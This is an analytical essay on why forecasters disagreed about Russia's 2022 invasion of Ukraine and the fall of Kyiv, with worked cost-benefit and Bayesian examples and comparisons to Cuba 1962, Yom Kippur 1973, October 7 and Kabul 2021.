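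## Why did people who saw the same troops disagree, and why did so many then expect Kyiv to fall?

Michael Kofman and the analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) followed the same Russian units in the same weeks, but only Kofman expected a large war. Most people who doubted the invasion believed the reports of troop movements but did not think Vladimir Putin would accept the consequences of a war. Many forecasters who had correctly predicted the invasion then expected Kyiv to fall within days or weeks, but it never fell.

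### The argument that Russia would hold back

Experts writing in English who thought an invasion unlikely mostly gave the same reason. As Driedger and Polianskii reconstruct it in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, the argument goes like this:

1. Leaders compare the expected costs and benefits of their options and choose the best one.
2. Invading Ukraine would do Russia great harm through casualties, a hostile occupation, sanctions and isolation, and this would weaken Putin's hold on power.
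3. Russia's leaders had enough information to know this.
4. They would therefore not invade.

Russia's leaders could have foreseen that invading would harm their country. Sanctions since 2014 had already cost Russia an estimated 2.5 to 3% of its annual output. Ukraine had invested heavily in its army. Prominent Russian experts had described the dangers in public, and the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences' centre for Ukrainian research warned of "another Afghanistan".

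But a leader can have the information and still not believe it. A leader who reasons as the experts assumed will attack if

*pB* − *C* > *W*

where *p* is the chance of victory, *B* is what victory is worth to him, *C* is the cost of the war and *W* is what he gets by holding back. In an invented example, victory is worth 100, the war costs 60 and holding back is worth 0. An analyst who puts the chance of victory at 30% gets 30 − 60 = −30 and expects peace. The leader, however, decides on his own figures. If he thinks victory is 90% certain and the war will cost only 30, he gets 90 − 30 = 60 and attacks. The analyst's figures can be right and her forecast still wrong.

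Driedger and Polianskii call Putin's error misplaced certainty, and they found several signs of it. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, and Western governments promptly froze them. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. The heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence said Putin doubted that the West would react forcefully, because energy prices were high and politics in France and Germany were changing. Officials who defected described a system in which people told their leaders what they wanted to hear.

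Putin also had some reason to be optimistic. After 2014, Western governments had largely exempted Russian oil and gas from sanctions. In the winter before the invasion, German leaders did not publicly threaten to cancel Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia.

The experts also misjudged Putin's appetite for risk. A risk-averse leader prefers a certain gain of 50 to a coin toss for 100 or nothing, while a risk-acceptant one prefers the coin toss. A study by Driedger found that Russia's leaders had accepted more risk in each successive attack, from Georgia in 2008 to the whole of Ukraine in 2022, but no such study existed before the invasion. The trend also peaks in 2022, so part of the evidence for it is the event it is meant to explain.

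The experts had a large body of research on how Russian elites enrich themselves, how the regime protects its own survival and how its earlier operations had limited the danger of a wider war. All of this suggested that Russia would be cautious. Some writers went further than the research allowed. Eugene Chausovsky described Russia's use of force as "rather conservative and risk-averse", which fitted the past record but did not follow from it. Others were more careful, such as Henry Hale, a specialist in Russian public opinion, who thought there might be no invasion if Putin understood the likely reaction at home, "as one hopes he does".

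ISW's analysts advised readers to look for solid evidence that Putin's thinking had changed before taking the apparent invasion plan at face value. Outsiders could hardly ever meet that standard, since they cannot observe a leader's thinking. Their best substitute was evidence of preparations, and ISW had already seen a good deal of it.

Driedger and Polianskii, who admit that they too had thought a full-scale invasion unlikely, conclude that the better forecasts considered several causes and were open about their assumptions. That is sensible advice, but this case is weak evidence for it, because once an invasion has happened, any hedged forecast of peace looks better than a confident one. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of a 40% chance of invasion gets 0.36 and a forecast of 5% gets 0.90. If Putin had not invaded, the forecasters who were confident of peace would have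 scored better.

### Costs to Russia and costs to Putin

A leader can stay in power despite a war that ruins the country. Aybars Tuncdogan argues in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (2025) that analysts treated Russia as a typical state, in which powerful insiders can punish a leader for a disaster.

His argument draws on selectorate theory, which proposes that leaders stay in office by keeping the support of a "winning coalition". In a democracy, the coalition includes voters, media and business. In an authoritarian state it is smaller and consists mainly of the security services, wealthy businessmen and regional bosses. New leaders risk losing power if many of these people desert them, but one in power for more than 20 years has had time to replace them with loyalists. On 21 February 2022, just before Putin signed decrees recognising the two separatist territories in eastern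 Ukraine, senior Russian officials had to endorse the decision on live television.

Tuncdogan thinks Putin's power made failure less dangerous to him personally. He thinks it also made false optimism more likely to survive, because loyalists shielded Putin from bad news, so he doesn't assume that Putin saw the likely losses clearly and accepted them.

Experts on Russia knew how powerful Putin was, but Tuncdogan thinks they treated his power as background. Two days before the invasion, Mark Galeotti, a leading British specialist, wrote that open aggression had become rare because it increasingly failed "basic cost-benefit tests". Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, later recalled that he had come to think an invasion was possible, but it seemed "such a self-evidently stupid move" that he assumed Putin had better options.

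This helps explain why the invasion was possible, but is little help in predicting when it would come. Putin was about as entrenched in April 2021, when a similar build-up ended without an invasion. Tuncdogan accepts that many long-serving leaders remain cautious or become more so, but still advises analysts to raise their risk estimates for such leaders. He doesn't compare how often entrenched and newer leaders start wars, so analysts who follow his advice can't know how large the increase should be.

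### Cost-benefit reasoning that led to the right answer

Rob Lee, who correctly thought a ground offensive more likely than limited strikes, also weighed Moscow's costs and benefits. So did Liana Fix and Michael Kimmage, who wrote in an article of 11 January 2022 that "an intervention now could be perceived as less costly than an intervention later". Their article is among the warnings Michaels collected.

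They point to *W*, the value of holding back, which the argument against invasion tended to leave out. In the invented example, the pessimistic analyst valued the war at −30 and peace at 0. Suppose the leader believes he will lose Ukraine for good if he waits, and values that at −40. He now attacks even if he rates his chances as low as the analyst does, because −30 is better than −40.

Reasoning about intent therefore did not fail as a method. Driedger and Polianskii say much the same, and add that a cost-benefit model can accommodate risk-taking, false optimism and a special attachment to Ukraine. But this flexibility lets a forecaster make the model predict either war or peace by adjusting four numbers that nobody can observe, so she needs outside evidence to constrain them.

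Margarete Klein, the German researcher who came to expect a wider invasion in February, combined the two kinds of evidence. She told readers to watch for shifts in the Kremlin's cost-benefit calculation, and she pointed to exercises for high-intensity combat and to supporting capabilities that Russia had added to the build-up since late December.

### Did the US and Britain have better evidence?

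In February 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into how American and British intelligence had known about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its reporters spoke to more than 100 senior intelligence officials and other sources in many countries, according to *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*, on the news site Censor.NET. US intelligence picked up signs for weeks that Putin might be planning an invasion, and in November 2021 Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to warn him. The CIA and MI6 had detailed and accurate information about the plans, according to a summary of the investigation by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Many officials elsewhere in Europe could not accept that such a large war was still possible on their continent.

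The evidence included satellite images and intercepted communications, but no firm proof that Putin had made the political decision to attack. Several former US officials told The Intercept (2022), a US news site, that they doubted the US could listen to Putin himself and thought it more likely that it had intercepted other people in the Russian government and armed forces. As Putin issued orders, more officials had to know about them and tell others. An invasion by well over 100,000 troops cannot stay secret among a few people the way a small raid can, so the decision behind it was easier to detect.

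American and British officials also started from a different assumption than their sceptical allies. According to the Guardian, the allies asked why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't. Someone who asks why he would expects peace until she finds a good reason for war, while someone who asks why he wouldn't expects an army already in position to attack unless something stops it.

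This assumption seems to have mattered, because many allied governments doubted the conclusions that Washington and London shared with them. But those allies may not have seen the evidence behind the conclusions. One German interviewee told Michaels that officials were sceptical of the American and British assessments because they did not know the sources. Others admitted that they had not been receptive enough to early warnings from eastern Europe. German foreign policy officials also told her that, like the experts, they had believed the high costs would keep Moscow from invading openly.

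The independent analysts Kofman, Lee and ISW all worked from public information and still disagreed, so secret intelligence cannot explain the difference between them. It probably does explain why the two governments were confident so early and expected such a large attack. It is impossible to say how much it contributed while the original intelligence remains secret.

### How the same evidence leads to different forecasts

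A second illustrative calculation with Bayes's theorem shows where analysts can disagree. An analyst starts with a 5% chance that Russia will invade, or odds of 1 to 19. She thinks a build-up of this size comes before 95% of invasions but also occurs in 20% of crises that end without one. That makes the build-up 4.75 times as likely if an invasion is coming (95 divided by 20), so her odds rise to 1 to 4, or 20%. She then learns that Russia has moved blood supplies to the border, which she considers ten times as likely if Russia plans to invade as if it is bluffing. Her odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%.

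The table shows what happens to colleagues who differ from her on just one point.

| Analyst | Start | After the build-up | After the blood supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst above | 5% | 20% | 71% |
| Starts from a lower chance | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| Thinks 60% of crises without an invasion see such a build-up | 5% | 8% | 45% |
| Thinks blood supplies are only twice as likely under a real plan | 5% | 20% | 33% |

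The colleague who started at 1% and the one who was unimpressed by the blood supplies end up with almost the same forecast, about one in three. They got there for different reasons, but someone who saw only their final forecasts could not tell. The colleague at 45% might be an experienced observer who remembered the build-up of spring 2021. People who have seen bluffs before are less alarmed by a new build-up, which is useful in most years.

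If all of them then receive intercepted orders that are five times as likely to turn up when the plan is real, the first analyst goes from 71% to 93%, and the one who started at 1% goes from 32% to 71%. Good secret evidence can therefore convince even a strong sceptic, if she trusts it. An official who has only another government's word that the orders exist may reasonably give them much less weight.

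A forecaster using this method can mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Armies also take medical units to realistic exercises, so the factor of ten must measure only how much the blood supplies add for someone who already knows about the troops.

### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

Predicting whether Russia would invade and predicting how the war would go were different skills. Astral Codex Ten graded a handful of prominent commentators a few days into the war, and most had got one right but not the other. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, correctly expected an invasion but then predicted that Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, who had forecast the invasion better than the Metaculus crowd, thought the Ukrainian side might collapse as the Afghan government's forces had in 2021.

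Edward Luttwak made the opposite mistake. He was right about Russia's shortage of troops but assumed that Putin, being "not a fool", would not attack. Several European intelligence services similarly doubted that Russia would attack because they doubted that its force could succeed.

These errors make sense if the forecasters assumed that Putin understood his own army. Those who expected him to attack then had reason to think Russia would win, while those who thought his force was too weak to win had reason to think he wouldn't attack. To predict both the attack and its failure, a forecaster had to believe that Putin was about to make a serious mistake.

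A few people did consider Ukraine's will to fight or its preparedness. On 21 December 2021 Gustav Gressel, whose writing Michaels studied, wrote that Moscow underestimated Kyiv's will to resist and would probably miscalculate as a result. He still thought Russia could attack successfully, though it was not yet ready to occupy territory for long. A week earlier, Mykhailo Samus had called the threat real but said Russia would find it harder to succeed because Ukraine was better prepared than before.

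### The forecasts that Kyiv would fall

Metaculus members had come to expect the invasion, but they did much worse at forecasting whether Kyiv would fall by 1 April. The probability they gave reached 90% on the first day of the war, then slipped to about 80% as the strength of the resistance became clear. On the first Saturday it dropped suddenly from 78% to 72%, after a defiant speech by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and a report that Ukrainian forces had repelled Russian paratroopers. It was still 69% on 28 February but had fallen to 14% by 14 March.

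Kyiv did not fall, so those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.48 and 0.02. The forecasters corrected themselves within three weeks, after seeing the two armies fight. Other platforms were less pessimistic. On 28 February, Manifold's play-money bettors still gave a 54% chance that Russia would control Kyiv in early April, although the person who set their question had more discretion in deciding the outcome.

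Professional analysts had said similar things before the invasion. *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?*, an article in The Bulwark, quotes scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who wrote in November 2021 that Russian forces would probably "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours". On 29 January 2022 the Economist suggested that Russia might reach Kyiv as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. Some US intelligence officials reportedly expected the city to fall within days.

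In the most detailed study of the error, *The Russia-Ukraine War* (CSIS, 2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien concluded that experts had grossly overestimated Russia's military and dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively. They examined 181 publications from 26 think tanks and from 19 newspapers and magazines, and held three workshops with some of the experts involved. They found that most of the analysis came from 10 to 20 people at think tanks in Washington.

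### Counting equipment and judging how armies fight

Before the war, published figures gave Russia 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. Many analysts took such figures from *The Military Balance*, an annual reference book that lists each country's personnel and equipment. In a foreword to the CSIS study (reprinted in part in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4*, 2024), the military historian Hew Strachan argues that these exact numbers drew attention away from will and morale, which are harder to quantify.

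An inventory lists an army's equipment, but the army's performance also depends on how much of that equipment it can bring to the battle, keep supplied and use skilfully, and on whether its soldiers will risk their lives. Suppose an attacker owns four times as many tanks as the defender but sends only half of them, and half of those run out of fuel or break down. If the defender can use all of its tanks, the two sides have the same number of working tanks in the battle, leaving aside any difference in the crews' skill.

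Some forecasts were wrong because analysts counted the wrong things. Russia had about 175,000 troops near the border, fewer than Ukraine's whole active army, to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. That is about 175 soldiers per kilometre, and many of them would not be combat troops. Strachan considers the force too small, and notes that marshes north of Kyiv and unfrozen ground kept Russian vehicles on the roads. Analysts could have worked this out from maps, weather reports and simple division, without knowing anything about Ukrainian morale.

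Other useful evidence never reached the people making the estimates. American, British and Canadian teams had spent years training Ukrainian soldiers and had seen them work. In Britain, at least, officials filed the trainers' reports as part of defence cooperation and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. Cohen and O'Brien mention two retired US generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, who were considerably more optimistic about Ukraine than most analysts, and say that some of the greatest optimists were soldiers who had advised or trained its forces. Two generals are a small sample, but the analysts whom Cohen and O'Brien criticise had specialised in the Russian military, and hardly any had studied the Ukrainian one.

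Cohen and O'Brien blame groupthink as well. The specialists formed a small community, cited one another and depended on its leading figures for their careers. Research funded by the US defence department also gave them little reason to play down Russian strength. This may well be true, but the experts' agreement doesn't prove it, because people who independently read the same misleading tables would also agree.

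### Could anyone have known?

Several specialists think these criticisms go too far. In April 2022, an analyst of the Russian military conceded in CNAS's *Start with the Political* that Russia had performed much worse than most specialists had expected, but warned against drawing simple conclusions about Russian military power in general. Bettina Renz gives the fullest defence in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), which answers articles that Cohen, O'Brien and others published in 2022.

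Renz denies that specialists generally expected a quick Russian victory. Many had warned for years against exaggerating Russian strength. She traces the exaggeration mainly to politicians and pundits who had ignored Russia's army until it seized Crimea in 2014. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll wrote in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become "the greater danger". Before the invasion, others said Russia was likely to have problems with supplies, command, morale and Ukrainian resistance.

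The two accounts cover different people. Renz counts as specialists only people who have a record of researching the Russian military and the necessary language skills, while Cohen and O'Brien looked more broadly at think tanks and the press. But Kofman can be quoted in support of both accounts. Renz quotes his warning that, beyond the first move of an operation, "it is difficult to predict how it might end". Strachan quotes an article Kofman wrote with Jeffrey Edmonds two days before the invasion, in which they said Ukraine's size made it impractical for its weaker forces to mount an effective defence.

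Renz also argues that better analysis would not have produced an accurate forecast. Morale and leadership are hard to measure, especially in an authoritarian state, and their effects change with the circumstances. Russia achieved its aims in Crimea and Syria despite poor morale and weak leadership, but these weaknesses prevented it from doing so in Ukraine. Outsiders also did not know which strategy the Kremlin would choose. It expected little resistance and set aims that the army arguably could not have achieved with any equipment.

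Cohen and O'Brien reasonably answer that if the course of a war is so hard to predict, analysts should have sounded much less sure. The same point counts against the Metaculus forecast, because someone who agreed with Renz had no reason to give Kyiv only a 10% chance of holding out until April.

A base rate might have encouraged caution. In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland cites Richard Ned Lebow's finding that countries that started wars lost 80% of those fought since 1945. Moving from a 20% chance of winning to 90% would take evidence 36 times more likely to appear before a victory than before a defeat, and a list of tanks is hardly evidence that strong. But a country can take a capital and still lose the war. American-backed forces took Kabul within weeks in 2001, and the United States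 lost the war 20 years later.

Rutland also counters the critics by noting that Russia held 27% of Ukraine's territory at its peak and still held 18% in October 2024. He thinks historians would call the war a Russian victory if it ended there. So the experts may have been less wrong about Russia's ability to seize land than about its ability to take Kyiv quickly.

Some overestimates may also have been deliberate caution. Renz notes that underestimating an enemy can be catastrophic, while overestimating one usually wastes resources. A defence planner may therefore prepare for a stronger Russia than she really expects. That is a reasonable way to plan, but anyone who reads the resulting estimate as a forecast will expect too many Russian victories. Cohen and O'Brien believe pessimism about Ukraine also made Western governments slower to arm it, which Renz considers possible but hard to verify.

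The forecasts about Kyiv complicate the idea that tracking capabilities works better than reasoning about intent. Russia's preparations were good evidence that it would attack, but they showed little about how well its army would fight. Forecasters also had to judge whether Ukrainians intended to fight back, and some relied on weak theories. Hanania had argued that a country with so few children would not tolerate the losses of an insurgency. According to Astral Codex Ten, he later wrote that Ukraine had been holding its own in the Donbas since 2014, and that this was a better clue he had overlooked.

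## Does tracking capability beat guessing intent in other wars and collapses?

In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, military preparations were a better guide than arguments about Putin's interests. One war isn't enough to establish whether this is usually true. In other crises, forecasters have gone wrong by trusting a theory about what the adversary wanted, watching the wrong capability, or mistaking a bluff for a real plan.

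### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, whose new Communist government the United States wanted to remove. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles there. US intelligence agencies had to judge whether the Soviets would also send nuclear missiles that could reach American cities.

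They answered on 19 September in a secret estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). They saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union "considerable military advantage", but thought such a base "would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely, and that the build-up was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government. On 14 October another U-2 photographed the missile sites.

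The CIA's director, John McCone, had disagreed with his analysts in a series of cables from his honeymoon in France. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode summarises them. On 10 September he wrote that he could hardly explain such costly air defences unless the Soviets wanted to hide something, such as medium-range missiles. The full text, the CIA's *Telegram 19372 to McCone, September 10*, adds that the defences seemed to exceed those of most Soviet satellite states.

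The analysts' reply is in the CIA's *Telegram 75341 from McCone, September 11* (1962). They thought the air defences had more reasonable explanations, and that the Soviets would probably not think an offensive base was worth risking American intervention. They also said that a sudden crackdown on refugees and travellers leaving Cuba, who were telling the Americans what they had seen, would suggest otherwise. McCone had also noticed that Cuba's travel rules were loose, and admitted that this did not fit well with expensive secrecy.

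McCone's inference is a famous example of reading intentions from capabilities, but he also reasoned about motives. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that McCone had told a White House group on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk. The U-2 found the air defences 19 days later, so the discovery strengthened a belief he already held. In his last cable, on 20 September, he argued that a Cuban base would give Moscow a strong bargaining position elsewhere. Smith cites one scholarly study that finds no interesting general lesson in McCone's success. That seems too harsh, since he asked a useful question about a specific, expensive deployment. But the evidence was weaker than it looks now, because a purely defensive build-up would also have included air defences.

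In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent defended the estimate his board had written. Over six months the agencies had collected more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could have related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have caught the analysts' attention, and all of those arrived after 19 September.

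Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed those leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro. Kent wrote that such a judgment assumes the foreign leader is sane, cannot decide on a whim without advisers, understands his country's interests and is well informed. The board missed the decision, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Sixty years later, many experts made much the same assumptions about Putin.

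Kent took some comfort that the United States reacted as strongly as his analysts had expected and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. The analysts had correctly judged the danger to the Soviet Union but misjudged how Khrushchev saw it. According to Smith, Khrushchev calculated that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Smith mainly criticizes the analysts for never checking their assumption about what Moscow understood.

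Like Grabo, Kent rejected worst-case forecasts because officials would soon stop listening. He also feared the forecasts could frighten officials into a bad decision.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

Israeli intelligence's mistake in 1973 is harder to classify. Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur, 6 October. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed "the conception", military intelligence's belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

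The analysts had a list of weapons to watch for, as in capability tracking, but the list came from a report about intentions. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the failure, an Egyptian source told Israel that President Anwar Sadat wanted long-range aircraft and Scud missiles before he went to war. The source was Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of the previous president. Israeli analysts added their own belief that the Arab states would not attack for years, because they would lose.

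Sadat then changed his mind. After April 1973 Marwan reported that Sadat now thought surface-to-air missiles could protect an army that crossed the Suez Canal and advanced five miles. Egypt didn't need to defeat the Israeli air force to do that. The analysts were still asking whether Egypt could win a full war, when it would have been more useful to ask whether it could seize a strip of land. Scuds arrived in August, but military intelligence didn't change its estimate.

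Meanwhile the visible evidence grew. Israeli aircraft photographed 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 batteries of surface-to-air missiles, up from two in May. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Zusia Keniezer, the military intelligence officer responsible for Jordan, concluded that war with Egypt and Syria was coming, but his superior called him an alarmist.

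On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. That day, Israeli military intelligence listed many signs of an attack in a 43-paragraph appraisal but still rated the probability of war as "low". It based this forecast on its belief that Egypt had not changed its view of how its forces compared with Israel's.

A false alarm had made the analysts more confident. In April Marwan had warned of war in mid-May, military intelligence had called it very unlikely, and no war came. On 3 October the head of research reminded Meir of this correct forecast. It was relevant evidence, but the situation had changed because, according to Brookings, many Egyptian artillery units, bridging equipment and air-defence missiles had stayed near the canal after the exercise ended in May.

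The confident forecast also limited what Israel learned. The intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, left some sensitive listening systems switched off. The Agranat Commission criticised him for not using additional means that might have produced important information.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* disputes that the analysts were dogmatic, arguing that governments have to act on working assumptions and that some will turn out wrong. That is true, and the analysts' assumption had worked in May, but the commission faulted them for keeping it after it had become obsolete.

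The Egyptian deception supports the case for watching preparations. Brookings describes an Israeli survey of about 4,000 prisoners, 95% of whom said they had learned of the war only on the morning it began. The Egyptian army could not hide its tanks, even though almost nobody in it could have revealed the decision to go to war.

### Hamas, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a rough version of the attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*.

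Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces Hamas hoped to build. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports that they considered it unrealistic and believed 11 days of fighting in May 2021 had deterred Hamas from major action. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) says the military's investigation found that senior officers had underestimated Hamas's capabilities and intentions.

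Israel was tracking some of Hamas's capabilities closely. Ynet reports that the general staff saw about 15,000 rockets as the main threat and devoted most of its intelligence effort in Gaza to them. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a ground attack involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Officers who watch capabilities still have to decide which ones matter, and that decision depends on the kind of attack they can imagine.

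Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. A paper from IDA, a US defence research institute, opens by quoting a warning that one of them, known as Sergeant V, emailed in late September or early October 2023. V pointed out that Hamas had trained for the plan and already had forces that knew how to execute it, so it was "no longer a plan only on paper". V also took the training as evidence that Hamas was determined to go ahead.

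The army did set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. At the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with that view, concluding that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar was being pragmatic and did not want escalation. Kent had doubted in 1964 that such exercises gave analysts better insight into the people actually in charge.

A few hours before the attack, the domestic security service, Shin Bet, also knew that Hamas operatives had activated 45 SIM cards since the evening of 5 October (Michigan Public, 2025). Its agents discounted this because a similar number had come online a year earlier. Their reasoning was sensible, but the absence of an attack that year didn't prove that nobody had been preparing one. Ynet reports that investigators later found Hamas had come close to launching the plan at least twice in 2022 and 2023 without Israeli intelligence noticing.

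Some Israeli officers expected Hamas to fear the consequences of an attack, and at least one of its commanders did. Raad Saad, who drew up the detailed plan, opposed carrying it out because he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. Sinwar and the military chief, Mohammed Deif, disagreed, and Saad lost his post. An outsider who understood Saad's reasoning perfectly could still have wrongly predicted that Hamas would not attack.

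One review committee concluded that Israel had enough good intelligence to raise an alert, according to Israel National News. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, the retired general who investigated the handling of Jericho Wall, blamed the failure in real time on reliance on technology. These inquiries are detailed but narrow. Numa's mandate covered only the military, and Israel still had no state commission of inquiry in October 2026, according to Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026). The published findings also don't show how often junior officers had sent similar warnings that proved wrong.

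### Kabul, August 2021

Both sides of the argument over Afghanistan used capability evidence. On 8 July 2021, President Joe Biden called it "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country after American troops left. He compared 300,000 Afghan government troops with about 75,000 Taliban, but the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

The Long War Journal, an American website, instead tracked control of territory. It estimated that the Taliban held fewer than 80 of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts in early May and more than 200 by mid-July. The US-led military command had stopped assessing district control in 2019 because it thought the figures were of little use to commanders.

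Territorial losses were better evidence than the size of the army because they reflected how the army was performing. Troop totals leave out supplies and morale, as they later did in the forecasts about Kyiv, and can include soldiers who exist only on the payroll. Losing districts also weakened the government further, since a garrison that expects to lose has good reason to surrender early.

Richard Hanania used this kind of evidence before the summer's losses. By his own later account, in May 2021 he gave a 55% chance that the Taliban would take Kabul by the end of the year. The government had been losing territory for years even with American military help, so he expected it to collapse without that help. He did not go higher because he was unsure of Biden's intent to stick to the withdrawal.

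Hanania says the Metaculus community put the chance of Kabul falling by 2026 at 60% and kept it there until a week before the city fell. Scored on their separate questions, Metaculus gets a Brier score of 0.16 and Hanania 0.20 (lower is better), but Metaculus's question allowed more than four extra years for Kabul to fall. If its forecasters had spread the risk evenly over that time, 60% by 2026 would have meant only about 12% by the end of 2021, for a score of 0.77. That score is too harsh, because they probably expected more of the danger to come soon after the withdrawal. More worrying, their forecast apparently did not rise while the Taliban took more than a hundred districts.

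Territorial losses can also be a misleading sign of collapse. The Taliban seized the city of Kunduz in 2015, but Afghan forces with American air support took it back within weeks. Someone who predicted the government's collapse from that loss would have been six years early. In 2021 the losses came just as the government's main source of support was leaving.

The German officials who told Michaels they had expected the prospect of heavy losses to deter Moscow also said they had foreseen the fall of Kabul. They said this afterwards, and Germany's badly prepared evacuation from Afghanistan raises doubts about how firmly they had expected it. But Ukraine was harder to forecast. The Taliban were already attacking by July, so forecasters had to judge whether the Afghan government could hold out, while in Ukraine they also had to judge whether Putin would order an invasion.

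Michaels proposes adding vulnerability, meaning weaknesses an attacker can exploit, to capability and intent. This fits Kabul well. The Taliban did not need to become much stronger in 2021, because their opponent was losing its protector. It also fits Gaza, where Israel had only a few companies of troops along the border on the morning of the attack.

### Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025 surprised Iranian commanders, several of whom died at home. But on 12 February the Washington Post had reported that US intelligence agencies expected Israel to strike Iran's nuclear programme by the middle of the year. The agencies thought Israel wanted to exploit Iran's weakness after earlier Israeli strikes had damaged its air defences.

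That forecast was public, dated and correct about the target and the timing. It combined all three elements: Israel had the aircraft, Iran had become more vulnerable, and Israeli leaders had long said they might attack. Evidence of preparation also appeared in the last two days, when the United States began moving some staff out of its embassy in Baghdad. Iranian leaders reportedly expected no attack before nuclear talks with the United States planned for 15 June. They knew what Israel's air force could do, so their mistake was about intent.

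This success should be weighed against the repeated predictions by commentators and officials, since at least 2008, that Israel would strike Iran's nuclear sites. Israel had some ability to carry out such strikes for most of that time.

### Build-ups that ended quietly

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, ten months before it invaded. According to an account in the Taipei Times, US intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. Biden was alarmed enough to call Putin a week before the speech and propose a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and a day later the Russian army announced the end of its exercises.

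It is unclear whether this was a false alarm. Biden's offer may have persuaded Putin to wait, or Putin may never have planned to attack that spring. The CIA never established when he decided to invade, but some of its analysts later thought he most likely did so in the first half of 2020. If they are right, people who saw the spring build-up as a sign of war had understood Putin's aim. Anyone who predicted war by the summer was wrong either way.

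The evidence in the autumn was better because it included more than troop numbers, and an analyst would have had trouble telling the two build-ups apart from those alone. The Taipei Times account mentions a new Russian programme to expand the reserves and intercepted military communications about steps that would make little sense without an invasion. American officials also saw signs of possible action west of the Dnieper River for the first time.

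Even a very expensive military step can be a bluff, so cost alone doesn't make it evidence of preparation for war. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan sent several hundred thousand troops to their border and kept them there for most of 2002. Both armies were able to attack, but neither invaded. India wanted Pakistan to act against militant groups, and a mobilisation that looked like the start of a war put more pressure on Pakistan than a less expensive gesture would have.

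In January 2024 Robert Carlin, a former US intelligence analyst, and Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist, wrote on the website 38 North that Kim Jong Un had made a strategic decision to go to war. They inferred his intent mainly from changes in North Korean policy and official statements, and said they did not know when or how war would start. Sceptics replied that North Korea was sending Russia large amounts of ammunition that it would need for a war of its own. North Korea did not attack in 2024 or 2025, so the sceptics, who relied on ammunition shipments, made the better forecast for those two years, although Carlin and Hecker's warning cannot be proved wrong because it gave no date.

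### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Leaders and intelligence services tend to use different evidence when they judge an adversary's intentions. Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports as well as interviews. She compared how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s with how American officials under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan judged the Soviet Union.

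She tested three explanations of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. They might look at changes in its military strength, or at actions that carry risks or limit its options, such as invading a neighbour or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation was that people notice the evidence that suits their beliefs and their job. She found that intelligence services relied heavily on counts of weapons and forces, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Political leaders gave more weight to their own theories and to vivid personal impressions. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote that he seemed a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

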